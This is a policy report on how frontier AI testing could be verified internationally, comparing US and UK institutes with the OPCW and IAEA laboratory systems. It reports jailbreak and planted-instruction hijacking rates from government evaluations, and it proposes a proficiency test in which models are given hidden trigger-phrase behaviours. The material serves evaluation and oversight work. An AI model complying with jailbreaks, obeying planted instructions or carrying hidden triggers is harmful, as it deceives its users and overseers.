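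In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carries the story, also reports that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that Congress began asking why in August. However, NIST lists guidance that the centre has issued under its new name, including practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The missing publications seem to be reports on how particular models performed, which are what the public most needs from a tester. Some people defend the closer tie to the White House because it could bring the centre more prominence and money. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British institute's.

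Britain's institute has changed less than the American one. When ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its leadership has also changed, from Adam Beaumont as interim director in late 2025 to Henry de Zoete as chief executive. But it has kept publishing test results, including embarrassing ones, under at least three prime ministers. The risk of depending on one government therefore varies by government, and the American experience is a poor guide to what would happen in Britain.

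### Many governments instead of one

An international body would have no single owner, but whether this protects it depends on how many members it takes to stop its work. Suppose, for illustration, that each member government has a 10% chance of turning against the body in any year, and that governments decide independently.

| Who can stop the work | Chance of a stoppage in a year |
|---|---|
| The one government that owns the tester | 10% |
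| Any one of 20 members | 88% |
| A majority of 20 members | Less than one in a million |
| One member that supplies most of the money or models | At least 10% |

The figure for at least one of 20 members is 1 − 0.9^20. The figure for a majority is too optimistic, because governments often follow their allies. A body that decides by majority is still much safer than a national institute, but one that gives every member a veto is much less safe. The last row is the most relevant to AI, because most frontier developers have the same home state. If that state supplies the models, a voting rule gives little protection against it.

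If a government can veto appointments to an international body, it can leave posts empty instead of disputing findings it dislikes. At the World Trade Organization, members appoint judges by consensus to the Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes. In September 2026 the United States blocked the selection of new judges for the 100th time, as part of a six-year blockade (Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*).

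A government can also leave and take its money with it. The United States left the Paris climate agreement on 27 January 2026 and is due to leave the wider UN climate convention in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). It also left the World Health Organization, where it had been the largest government donor, that January. An AI body could reduce this danger by capping any member's share of the budget or by starting with an endowment. Neither measure would make up for losing access to the American models it had been testing if the United States left.

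Some international organisations still stay fairly independent of their members. In *Beyond Institutional Design*, Ranjit Lall (2017) tried to explain why some organisations perform better than others. Lall assembled the first quantitative data set on the subject, covering about fifty organisations. The performance measures came partly from official reviews in which donor governments had begun grading the organisations they funded. Lall also compared three food agencies in detail: the Food and Agriculture Organization, the World Food Programme and the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

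Lall found that international organisations were held back more by member states using them for narrow national purposes than by officials pursuing their own aims, which is a common worry. Organisations did better when their staff could set policy without much interference, but writing independence into a founding document did not secure it. In practice, independence came from technically complex work, which governments found hard to supervise, and from alliances with non-state actors such as charities, companies and other international bodies.

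This is good evidence that independence from governments helps, but donors did some of the grading and may have given high marks to organisations that served them well. Good performance may also have come first and earned the staff their freedom. And none of the organisations in the sample was testing a product that its members regarded as the key to military and economic power.

An intergovernmental AI tester would have one of Lall's two sources of independence from the start, since few diplomats could second-guess its analysis of an agent's behaviour. The other source, support from allies, is more awkward because the most useful allies would be AI companies, which can supply models and expertise but are also the organisations the body would have to judge.

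### Would a rival believe the results?

The American centre's evaluations of Chinese models are the best available test of whether a national body can convince people outside its own country. Trump's AI Action Plan directed the centre to study Chinese frontier models, and it published its first evaluation in September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other federal agencies (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*).

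On hacking and software engineering, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The safety gap was larger. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task.

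These are ordinary security measurements, which a Chinese tester could repeat. Another result depends more on who designs the test. The centre found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, but its summary mentions no matching test for official American narratives. Even if every figure in such a report were correct, a reader in a third country could still think that a competitor had chosen the questions.

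The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the report as proof that American AI "dominates" and that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". American models are also foreign to users in France or Indonesia. The consultant Divyansh Kaushik compared the Chinese models to "Huawei on steroids", according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

The centre's later work is more even-handed than this launch might suggest, and includes favourable findings about Chinese models that a pure propaganda office would not have volunteered. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* called that model the most capable from China at its release, though still behind the leading American models. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out. A summary by NIST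 (2026) adds that it seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than the other Chinese open models tested.

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 shows both how careful the work was and why a rival might still reject it. DeepSeek's own figures put the model about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. The centre concluded that it was about eight months behind the frontier. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* gives the scores:

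| Test | Subject | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 94% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Software | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 46% | 32% |
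| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 63% | 46% |

The Chinese model matches or nearly matches Opus 4.6 on the first six tests and falls 14 to 17 points behind on the last three. To combine such scores, the centre used a method from school examinations, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together:

chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

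The centre then rated the models' ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 should solve it about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

The result also depends on how the tests are weighted. The centre gave its five subjects equal weight and split each subject's weight among its tests. If it had used only these nine tests, the last three would have carried half the weight. Two of those three, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, use questions that outsiders cannot freely see.

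Keeping test questions private makes sense because models may have seen public ones in training. The centre also chose its tests before seeing the results, used DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of the company's own scores to check that the model was running properly. It reported that DeepSeek's model was cheaper than a comparable American one on five of seven tests. But someone in Beijing who doubts the eight-month gap has to take much of the evidence on trust from a US government department whose minister wants American AI to dominate.

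Chinese officials have mostly responded to other American claims. In March 2025, after reports that parts of the Commerce Department, the centre's parent, had banned DeepSeek from government devices, a foreign ministry spokeswoman objected to "politicizing trade and technological issues" (Zhou (2025), *China opposes politicizing trade and tech issues*). In 2026 the United States accused Chinese developers of distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). China's commerce ministry denied the accusation and argued that the practice was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. When American intelligence agencies repeated the charge in September, the foreign ministry called it "unfounded accusations and smears" (The Next Web, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

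These statements weren't replies to the evaluations, so they can't show that China rejects the scores, but they do make it unlikely that China would accept an American finding it disliked. An international body could reduce this problem by using a test that no single government had written. It could collect secret questions from several countries, let experts from each check that the set was fair, and run the same set on American and Chinese models.

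### Politics inside an international body

An international exam board would also face disputes over its membership. Ukraine abstained over a Russian nominee to the UN panel, and critics later raised the panel members' ties to AI donors. If the board's members had to approve questions by consensus, they might remove every question on which one of them expected to do badly, probably starting with those on censorship.

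Wording can suffer as well. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* reports that the network of national institutes dropped the word from its name. The British and American institutes had already removed it from theirs, and the network ended up using its most powerful members' vocabulary. According to Hendrix, American diplomats have been under instructions since September 2026 to replace every reference to AI in US documents and positions with "Super Intelligence". A body that needed American agreement to its reports might first have to negotiate what to call AI.

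This is a smaller problem for test scores than for prose. Governments can negotiate much more easily over whether a result is "concerning" than over whether a model broke into a network in 12 runs out of 12. An international body would protect its credibility best if its staff could publish scores and methods without the members' approval, and left disputes about what the scores mean to a separate political meeting.

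### Customer, promoter and opponent in court

A government usually has other dealings with the companies whose models it tests. The American government's dealings with Anthropic in 2026 are an extreme example.

The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence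 its models was a security risk. In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

Meanwhile, other parts of the same government were dealing with the company in quite different ways.

| Part of the US government | What it did in 2026 | Its role |
|---|---|---|
| Testing centre | Renegotiated its agreement to test Anthropic's models | Tester |
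| Commerce Department, the centre's parent | Restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Regulator |
| Pentagon | Designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Former customer |
| Government lawyers | Defended the designation in court | Opponent |

These roles can give a tester conflicting incentives. A report that Anthropic's models were unsafe could have helped the government's lawyers, and a favourable one could have embarrassed them. The roles also raise overlapping technical questions. A company that can alter its model after delivery can fix a weakness that a tester finds, but the government persuaded the appeals court that this kind of influence was itself a danger.

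No published evidence shows that the dispute changed a test result, but the reported removal of Burns suggests that it reached the centre's leadership. The centre's agreements were already open to political direction. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the centre renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives. The White House also wants to export the country's whole AI system, "from chips to models to standards" (White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*), and a harsh report on an American company's model could reduce that programme's foreign sales.

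A government that buys AI systems can still test them honestly, because a buyer normally wants to know what is wrong with a product. According to NIST, the centre has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, evaluate AI systems before purchase. Testing is more likely to be compromised when the same government is also selling the product abroad or is in a dispute with its maker. Britain has a milder version of this conflict, since the announcement that renamed its institute also introduced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

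An international body with no army, export policy or large procurement budget would avoid most of this. However, it would also miss things that people learn about a technology by buying, using and regulating it. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that Tony Oweke, the former UN negotiator who helped to create the UN panel, sees a gap in expertise between the companies and the governments and international bodies meant to keep them in check.

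International bodies tend to close that gap by giving the companies a role. The UN's telecommunications agency launched an AI commission in July 2026 with more than 40 founding members, including figures from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. An inspectorate would be tempted to do the same, since most people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a developer or hope to. It could require staff to sell their shares and to wait before joining a company they had tested. These rules would make hiring harder, and a national institute could adopt them too. An international body would need to work nearly as closely with the companies as the British institute does, so its advantage over a national institute is its independence from governments.

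### What a treaty could add

Treaty rights are the one advantage no national institute could copy. If a company refuses inspectors whom its government has promised to admit, the government has to make the company admit them or break the treaty. The refusal becomes a dispute between states, subject to the treaty's penalties.

A treaty also makes withdrawal slower and more visible. The White House held up British testing in autumn 2026 with an informal request that became public only through the press. The United States had to give a year's notice to leave the Paris Agreement. Frontier models come out every few weeks, so a year of guaranteed access would cover many releases. A government could still obstruct inspectors without leaving, as Iran has done with the IAEA, but it would have to do so openly.

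But a treaty binds only the states that accept it, and equal inspection rights would not benefit the United States and China equally. The American centre can already test China's open-weight models after release, so a right to do that would give the United States almost nothing. A right to test unreleased models would open stronger American models to inspectors from a body in which China had a vote. The United States would gain more from a right to check training runs and data centres in China, but that would be far more intrusive, and China might refuse it for the same reasons that the United States would.

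Neither government has offered anything of the kind. Hendrix quotes the stated aim of American policy as "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". When Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they did agree on "minimum guardrails", but Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting.

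The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). Such a promise is also one of the hardest to verify, because an inspector would have to see inside a command system to know who had made a decision.

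China talks about cooperation more warmly, and in July 2025 it proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela joined, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*). The United States is not a member.

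The agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that it is outside the UN system, although UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres called it a "natural development" of a plan Xi put forward in 2023.

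The plainest list of what WAICO will do comes from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, six of which joined WAICO. WAICO's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make systems work together and support open-source software (RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026)). The list includes neither testing nor inspection. WAICO is therefore good evidence that dozens of states can agree on an AI organisation within a year, but they did so without asking anyone to accept inspections. The 21 governments that called in September for a body to "verify compliance" want something much more demanding.

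Oweke thinks it will be "an extremely uphill task" to persuade the United States and its allies to give the UN a larger role. Stokel-Walker writes that governments can next review the UN's AI panel and its companion forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in 2027 or 2028.

Washington and Beijing have found it easier to agree on reporting accidents. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling incidents that involve AI (ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026)). Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, also suggests that international action on incidents might be achievable, because their effects cross borders. A treaty could start by obliging governments to report serious incidents to a common staff, who could ask questions about them. The staff would have a legal right to information that companies now disclose voluntarily,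 though they would not see models before release.

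## Could national institutes do the testing for an international body?

An international staff that received reports of AI accidents could also receive test results. The international body would set the testing methods, check that each national institute was competent, and compare their results. The institutes would go on testing the models themselves, so the international body would never have to ask a company for an unreleased model.

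The national record is much more relevant to this arrangement than to an agency with its own testers. The American centre would still test American models, with the same staff, company agreements and classified facilities, so its forty-odd evaluations are evidence about the work it would do. But the centre has never had to let a foreign body check its results, or report findings to governments that might use them against American companies. Chemical and nuclear laboratories have worked under comparable arrangements for decades.

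### How the chemical weapons laboratories work

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has its own inspectors but relies on national laboratories to analyse samples that leave an inspected site. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries. The United States, China, Russia, India and South Korea have two each, and Iran and Pakistan have one each. Most of the 29 belong to armed forces or defence ministries. OPCW (2019) counted 22 laboratories in 18 countries, and OPCW (2024) counted 30 in 25.

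To join, a laboratory needs an accredited quality system and good marks in its last three proficiency tests, meaning three As or two As and a B. The latest test ran from October 2025 to March 2026, and OPCW (2026) describes how it went:

1. A South Korean defence laboratory prepared samples with seven added chemicals.
2. Thirty laboratories analysed them, five of them as an unmarked trial.
3. A Spanish laboratory reviewed the reports.
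4. The OPCW discussed its draft marks with the participants and gave them two weeks to comment.
5. It then published each laboratory's result by name. Of the 25 marked laboratories, 12 got an A for proving all seven chemicals, 8 got a B for proving six, 3 got a C and 2 got a D.

A laboratory must support every chemical it names with sufficient data. A Hungarian military laboratory named all seven chemicals but got a D because its data were not sufficient for any of them. A laboratory that makes a mistake must explain the cause and what it has done to fix it before it can enter the next test. If a designated laboratory does badly, the OPCW can suspend it or withdraw its status, and then stops sending it real samples. Four of the 29 were under suspension in March 2026, presumably the four in India, Japan, Poland and Romania that got a C or a D in recent tests.

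Rival states help run these tests. For the 2026 test on biomedical samples, OPCW (2025) announced that a British defence laboratory would help prepare the samples and a Chinese military laboratory would help evaluate the results.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out how a real sample is handled. The site's staff take it while inspectors watch, and the inspected state may keep a portion. The inspectors analyse it on the spot if possible. Otherwise the OPCW's director-general chooses the laboratories, at least two of which must analyse it, and the OPCW's own staff compile the results. A state that disputes the finding can test the portion it kept. The OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* explains that the organisation does not disclose which laboratories did a particular job, which should make it harder for governments to pressure them.

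When US Congress (1998) passed the law that put the convention into effect, it banned the transfer of any sample taken in the United States to a laboratory abroad. It also let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. The United States has two designated laboratories, so it could satisfy the two-laboratory rule without a foreign laboratory ever analysing a sample from an American site. A government that insisted on these limits for chemicals would probably insist on similar ones for its most advanced AI models.

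### How the IAEA shares out its samples

The IAEA uses national laboratories mainly for environmental samples, which inspectors often collect by wiping surfaces in a nuclear facility with a piece of cotton. Dust on the cotton can reveal work that a state has not declared. *Bulk Analysis of International Atomic Energy Agency Environmental Samples* explains that all these samples go first to the agency's clean laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria. Staff there screen them for radioactivity, replace their labels with a code, and divide them between the agency's own laboratory and outside ones. The laboratories identify, for example, which isotopes of uranium and plutonium are present, and the agency's analysts compare the results with what the state has declared.

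The national laboratories therefore measure the samples, and only the agency draws conclusions about a country. A laboratory technician may not know which country a sample came from.

An older IAEA fact sheet lists a network of 18 outside laboratories in nine countries. The network has since grown to 26 laboratories in 14 countries, according to *Network of Analytical Laboratories*, a page by SRNL, one of the network's seven American members.

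The agency could not do this work alone. *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand*, written when the network had 25 laboratories, reports that the agency's own laboratory at Seibersdorf could handle no more than 20% of the environmental samples. Over a decade, samples had doubled from about 300 to 600 a year, while the number of laboratories had hardly grown. Microscopy Australia quotes a letter in which the agency thanked an Australian member of the network and said that few laboratories have the specialised methods needed.

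But the agency analyses nearly all its samples of nuclear material itself, so it has scientists who can recognise poor work by others. An AI secretariat made up entirely of diplomats could not recognise poor testing, so it would need at least a small technical team, which could keep in practice by testing open-weight models.

### Proposals for AI

The best-known AI proposal of this kind, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), goes further than sharing out tests. It suggests that states set up an International AI Organization to certify countries, not companies. Each country would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check that the country's rules and enforcement met international standards. Members could ban imports of any product whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country, so a government that wanted its companies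 to sell abroad would have a reason to comply.

This approach, called jurisdictional certification, avoids sending foreign inspectors into companies. But it assumes that there are national rules to inspect, and neither Britain nor the United States yet requires developers to submit models for testing. The import ban would also be hard to use against the United States, because importing countries would lose access to most of the best models.

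In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would harmonise and monitor national rules. The incentive would be access to chips, since only countries with certified rules could import the most advanced ones. Belfield expects the agency to grow out of the network of national institutes in stages, from first evaluations to compliance monitoring and then trial inspections of data centres. The threat of losing access to chips would be strongest against countries that buy them abroad and weakest against the United States, whose export controls the plan builds on. Belfield concedes that the plan would be much less compelling if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power.

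Before the network first met in November 2024, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed three tiers of membership. Core members would have established institutes and strong cybersecurity, and only they would vote. Associate members would join working groups and see selected material. Companies, universities and international organisations could be observers. The paper suggested admitting particular Chinese organisations as associates or observers, since the United States and its allies might not accept the Chinese government.

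Tiers would let an institute join before it could test a frontier model. The weak point is the proposed secretariat, in which the most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, would hold permanent seats and other core members would take turns. The two main testers would then lead the body that assesses their work. At the OPCW, laboratories help to run the tests, but the organisation's own staff award the marks.

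The University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative has also looked at how to divide the work. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop whose participants saw the institutes as evaluators and developers of standards, with a network to coordinate them internationally. Later that year, *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, written by a larger group, examined which functions belong at the international level.

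Setting the methods raises a separate problem, because the states with the most expertise aren't the ones whose agreement would carry the most weight. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, compares three groups that might write standards:

| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
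| Like-minded states, including the US, the UK and the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with those states | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All interested states | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

Fort would use all three for different standards. For shared testing, the like-minded group could write the first version of a hacking test quickly, but China would have little reason to accept a threshold it had no part in setting.

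More recent work considers how to verify an agreement to slow AI development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that evaluating another country's systems could build trust that everyone is complying. Evaluations would also measure progress in capabilities more directly than a limit on computing power. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a cap on the computing power used in training, which the parties would lift when certain conditions were met. A new organisation would set the conditions after a fixed period. Finke warns that even a clearly worded condition may be hard to apply, because every party has to trust the evidence that it has been met. Institutes from two countries could supply such evidence if they tested the same model and got the same result.

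### One American model and two institutes

Suppose an American company has finished a new model and governments have agreed to share testing. The American centre tests it first, the British institute repeats part of the work, and an international secretariat receives a short list of agreed results. The list gives the model's cryptographic hash, the scores, the number of runs, and whether the model crossed an agreed danger level. The secretariat doesn't see the model, the transcripts or any secret questions.

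| Step | Who does it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the tests and on what to share | Member states | Any member, if they decide by consensus |
| Supply the model with reduced safeguards | Developer | Developer, while testing is voluntary |
| Run all the tests and lodge the results under seal | American centre | US government |
| Choose the second institute and the tests to repeat | Secretariat | US government, if it may reject an institute |
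| Give the second institute access | Developer | Developer or US government |
| Repeat the chosen tests | British institute | British government |
| Send the agreed results to the secretariat | Both institutes | Either government |
| Compare the results and report to members | Secretariat | Members, if they must approve the report |

The seal stops the American centre from adjusting its scores after it hears what the British found. The secretariat chooses which tests to repeat only after the American centre has submitted its results, so the centre cannot take care over those tests and neglect the others.

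The US government could in practice stop the first test, the British repeat or the release of the results, even if a treaty made doing so a breach. The chemical weapons treaty offers a way to limit one of the smaller vetoes, the power to object to a particular institute. Under that treaty, a state may reject a named inspector in advance without giving a reason, but once it has notice of an inspection it cannot ask for anyone on the team to be removed. Governments could likewise object to an institute when the secretariat drew up its list, but not once a model was ready to test.

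The illustrative success rates used earlier, 0.86 for a home institute and 0.42 for an outsider, show what the shared design would gain. If the two tests succeeded or failed independently, then

chance that both succeed = 0.86 × 0.42 = 0.36

chance that only the home institute succeeds = 0.86 × 0.58 = 0.50

The secretariat would therefore receive an American result that nobody had checked in half of all cases. That is more than it would get from an agency that the United States had shut out, but members would have to decide how far to believe the result. The two chances are not actually independent, because a government worried about one model might hold up both tests.

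The secretariat would also have to interpret disagreements between institutes' results. An AI agent may succeed in one run and fail in the next, whereas a chemical is either in the sample or not. If a model's true success rate is 50% and each institute runs it 12 times, the rates they measure could easily differ by up to 40 percentage points through chance alone. With 100 runs each, that range shrinks to about 14 points. The extra runs would be cheap, since a hundred would come to about $17,000 at the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on the Zero Energy range.

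For dangerous abilities, the secretariat could use a simpler rule and accept the higher of two institutes' well-documented results, because success in a test is much stronger evidence than failure. An institute would then gain nothing by testing carelessly or hiding a bad result if the other found the danger.

### Are there enough good testers?

The British institute appears in this example because there are few alternatives. The OPCW can suspend four laboratories and still have 25 to choose from. Of the AI network's ten members, only the British and American institutes have published tests of unreleased frontier models. Suspending one would leave nobody to check the other's work, so the secretariat would be reluctant to do it.

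In their 2026 study of the joint tests, Adan and colleagues argue that independent evaluators need freedom to use their own judgement, the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and enough continuity to keep going. In the twelve African AI evaluation projects they examined, evaluators who designed a test but did not control the resources behind it were at most partly independent. A second institute that only repeated American tests on American computers would control neither the design nor the resources, and it would repeat any mistake in the design. It should therefore be free to add some tests of its own.

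The OPCW's work with chemical laboratories shows how more countries could qualify. It pairs experienced laboratories with newer ones, and the two exchange staff. Newcomers can also take a proficiency test without being graded. Kenya's government chemists took the ungraded test in the latest round and proved the presence of three of the seven chemicals. A Nigerian food and drug agency took the graded test and got a B.

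An AI proficiency test could use open-weight models, so the organisers wouldn't need any company's permission. One institute would train several hidden behaviours into a copy of a model, such as giving false answers about a particular subject or ignoring its safety rules when a prompt contains a certain phrase. The other institutes would have a few weeks to find these behaviours, without knowing how many there were. As in the chemical tests, an institute would get credit only for findings it could prove. The organisers could also include an untouched copy, to identify institutes that report hidden behaviours where there are none.

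Such a test would measure skill at finding hidden faults, which is only part of the work. In a second exercise, institutes could try to get the best performance out of a model whose abilities the organisers already knew well. Both exercises would have to change often. The OPCW holds two environmental tests a year, so a laboratory needs well over a year to earn three good marks. An AI institute on that schedule would qualify to test models that were by then several generations old.

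### Would an institute protect its own developers?

Most of the OPCW's laboratories belong to governments with military interests, so the risk of bias is not unique to AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency reduces this risk by hiding where a sample came from. That would not work well for a frontier model, because the tester needs the developer's help and can often find out who made the model by talking to it.

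A second institute is the main protection left, but it has interests too. The British institute depends on American companies and Washington for much of its access, so it might hesitate to contradict the American centre in public. A Chinese tester would have the opposite incentive and might exaggerate any fault it found in an American model. Matching results from American and Chinese institutes would be very convincing, but Washington would be most likely to refuse that pairing.

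The secretariat could look for bias over time instead of in a single case. If the American centre regularly scored American models lower on dangerous abilities than other institutes did, but its scores for Chinese models matched theirs, that would suggest bias. The secretariat could make this comparison using open-weight models from both countries, but a government that knew this could cheat only on closed models.

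### A model cannot be split like a sample

A chemist can send portions of a sample to different laboratories, each large enough to analyse but too small to make a weapon from. A model's weights can't be shared this way, because half of them would be useless to a tester and the whole file would give a second institute everything the developer wants to protect.

The second institute can repeat a test without the file by sending its tasks to the developer's servers, as outside testers commonly do now. The developer could then see the questions, which is acceptable for public tests but not for secret ones. An information barrier could hide short questions from the developer. Either the developer or its government could still cut the connection at any time.

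Another option is for institutes to share their test transcripts. The British institute could check the American centre's transcripts without access to the model. It would notice scoring errors and signs that the model had cheated, but it could not tell whether the centre had prompted the model badly or left out some runs. Some transcripts would also be too dangerous to send abroad, such as those containing working instructions for a weapon.

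The testers could travel instead. Under the chemical weapons treaty, on-site analysis is already preferred, either with the inspectors' own approved equipment or by the inspected state's staff while the inspectors watch. A British team could run its part of the tests inside an American government facility and take home only the agreed results. This would fit the American rule that samples stay in the country, and the developer would not have to send anything abroad. The American government could still refuse to let the team in, but a treaty could require it to say so by a set date before the model's release.
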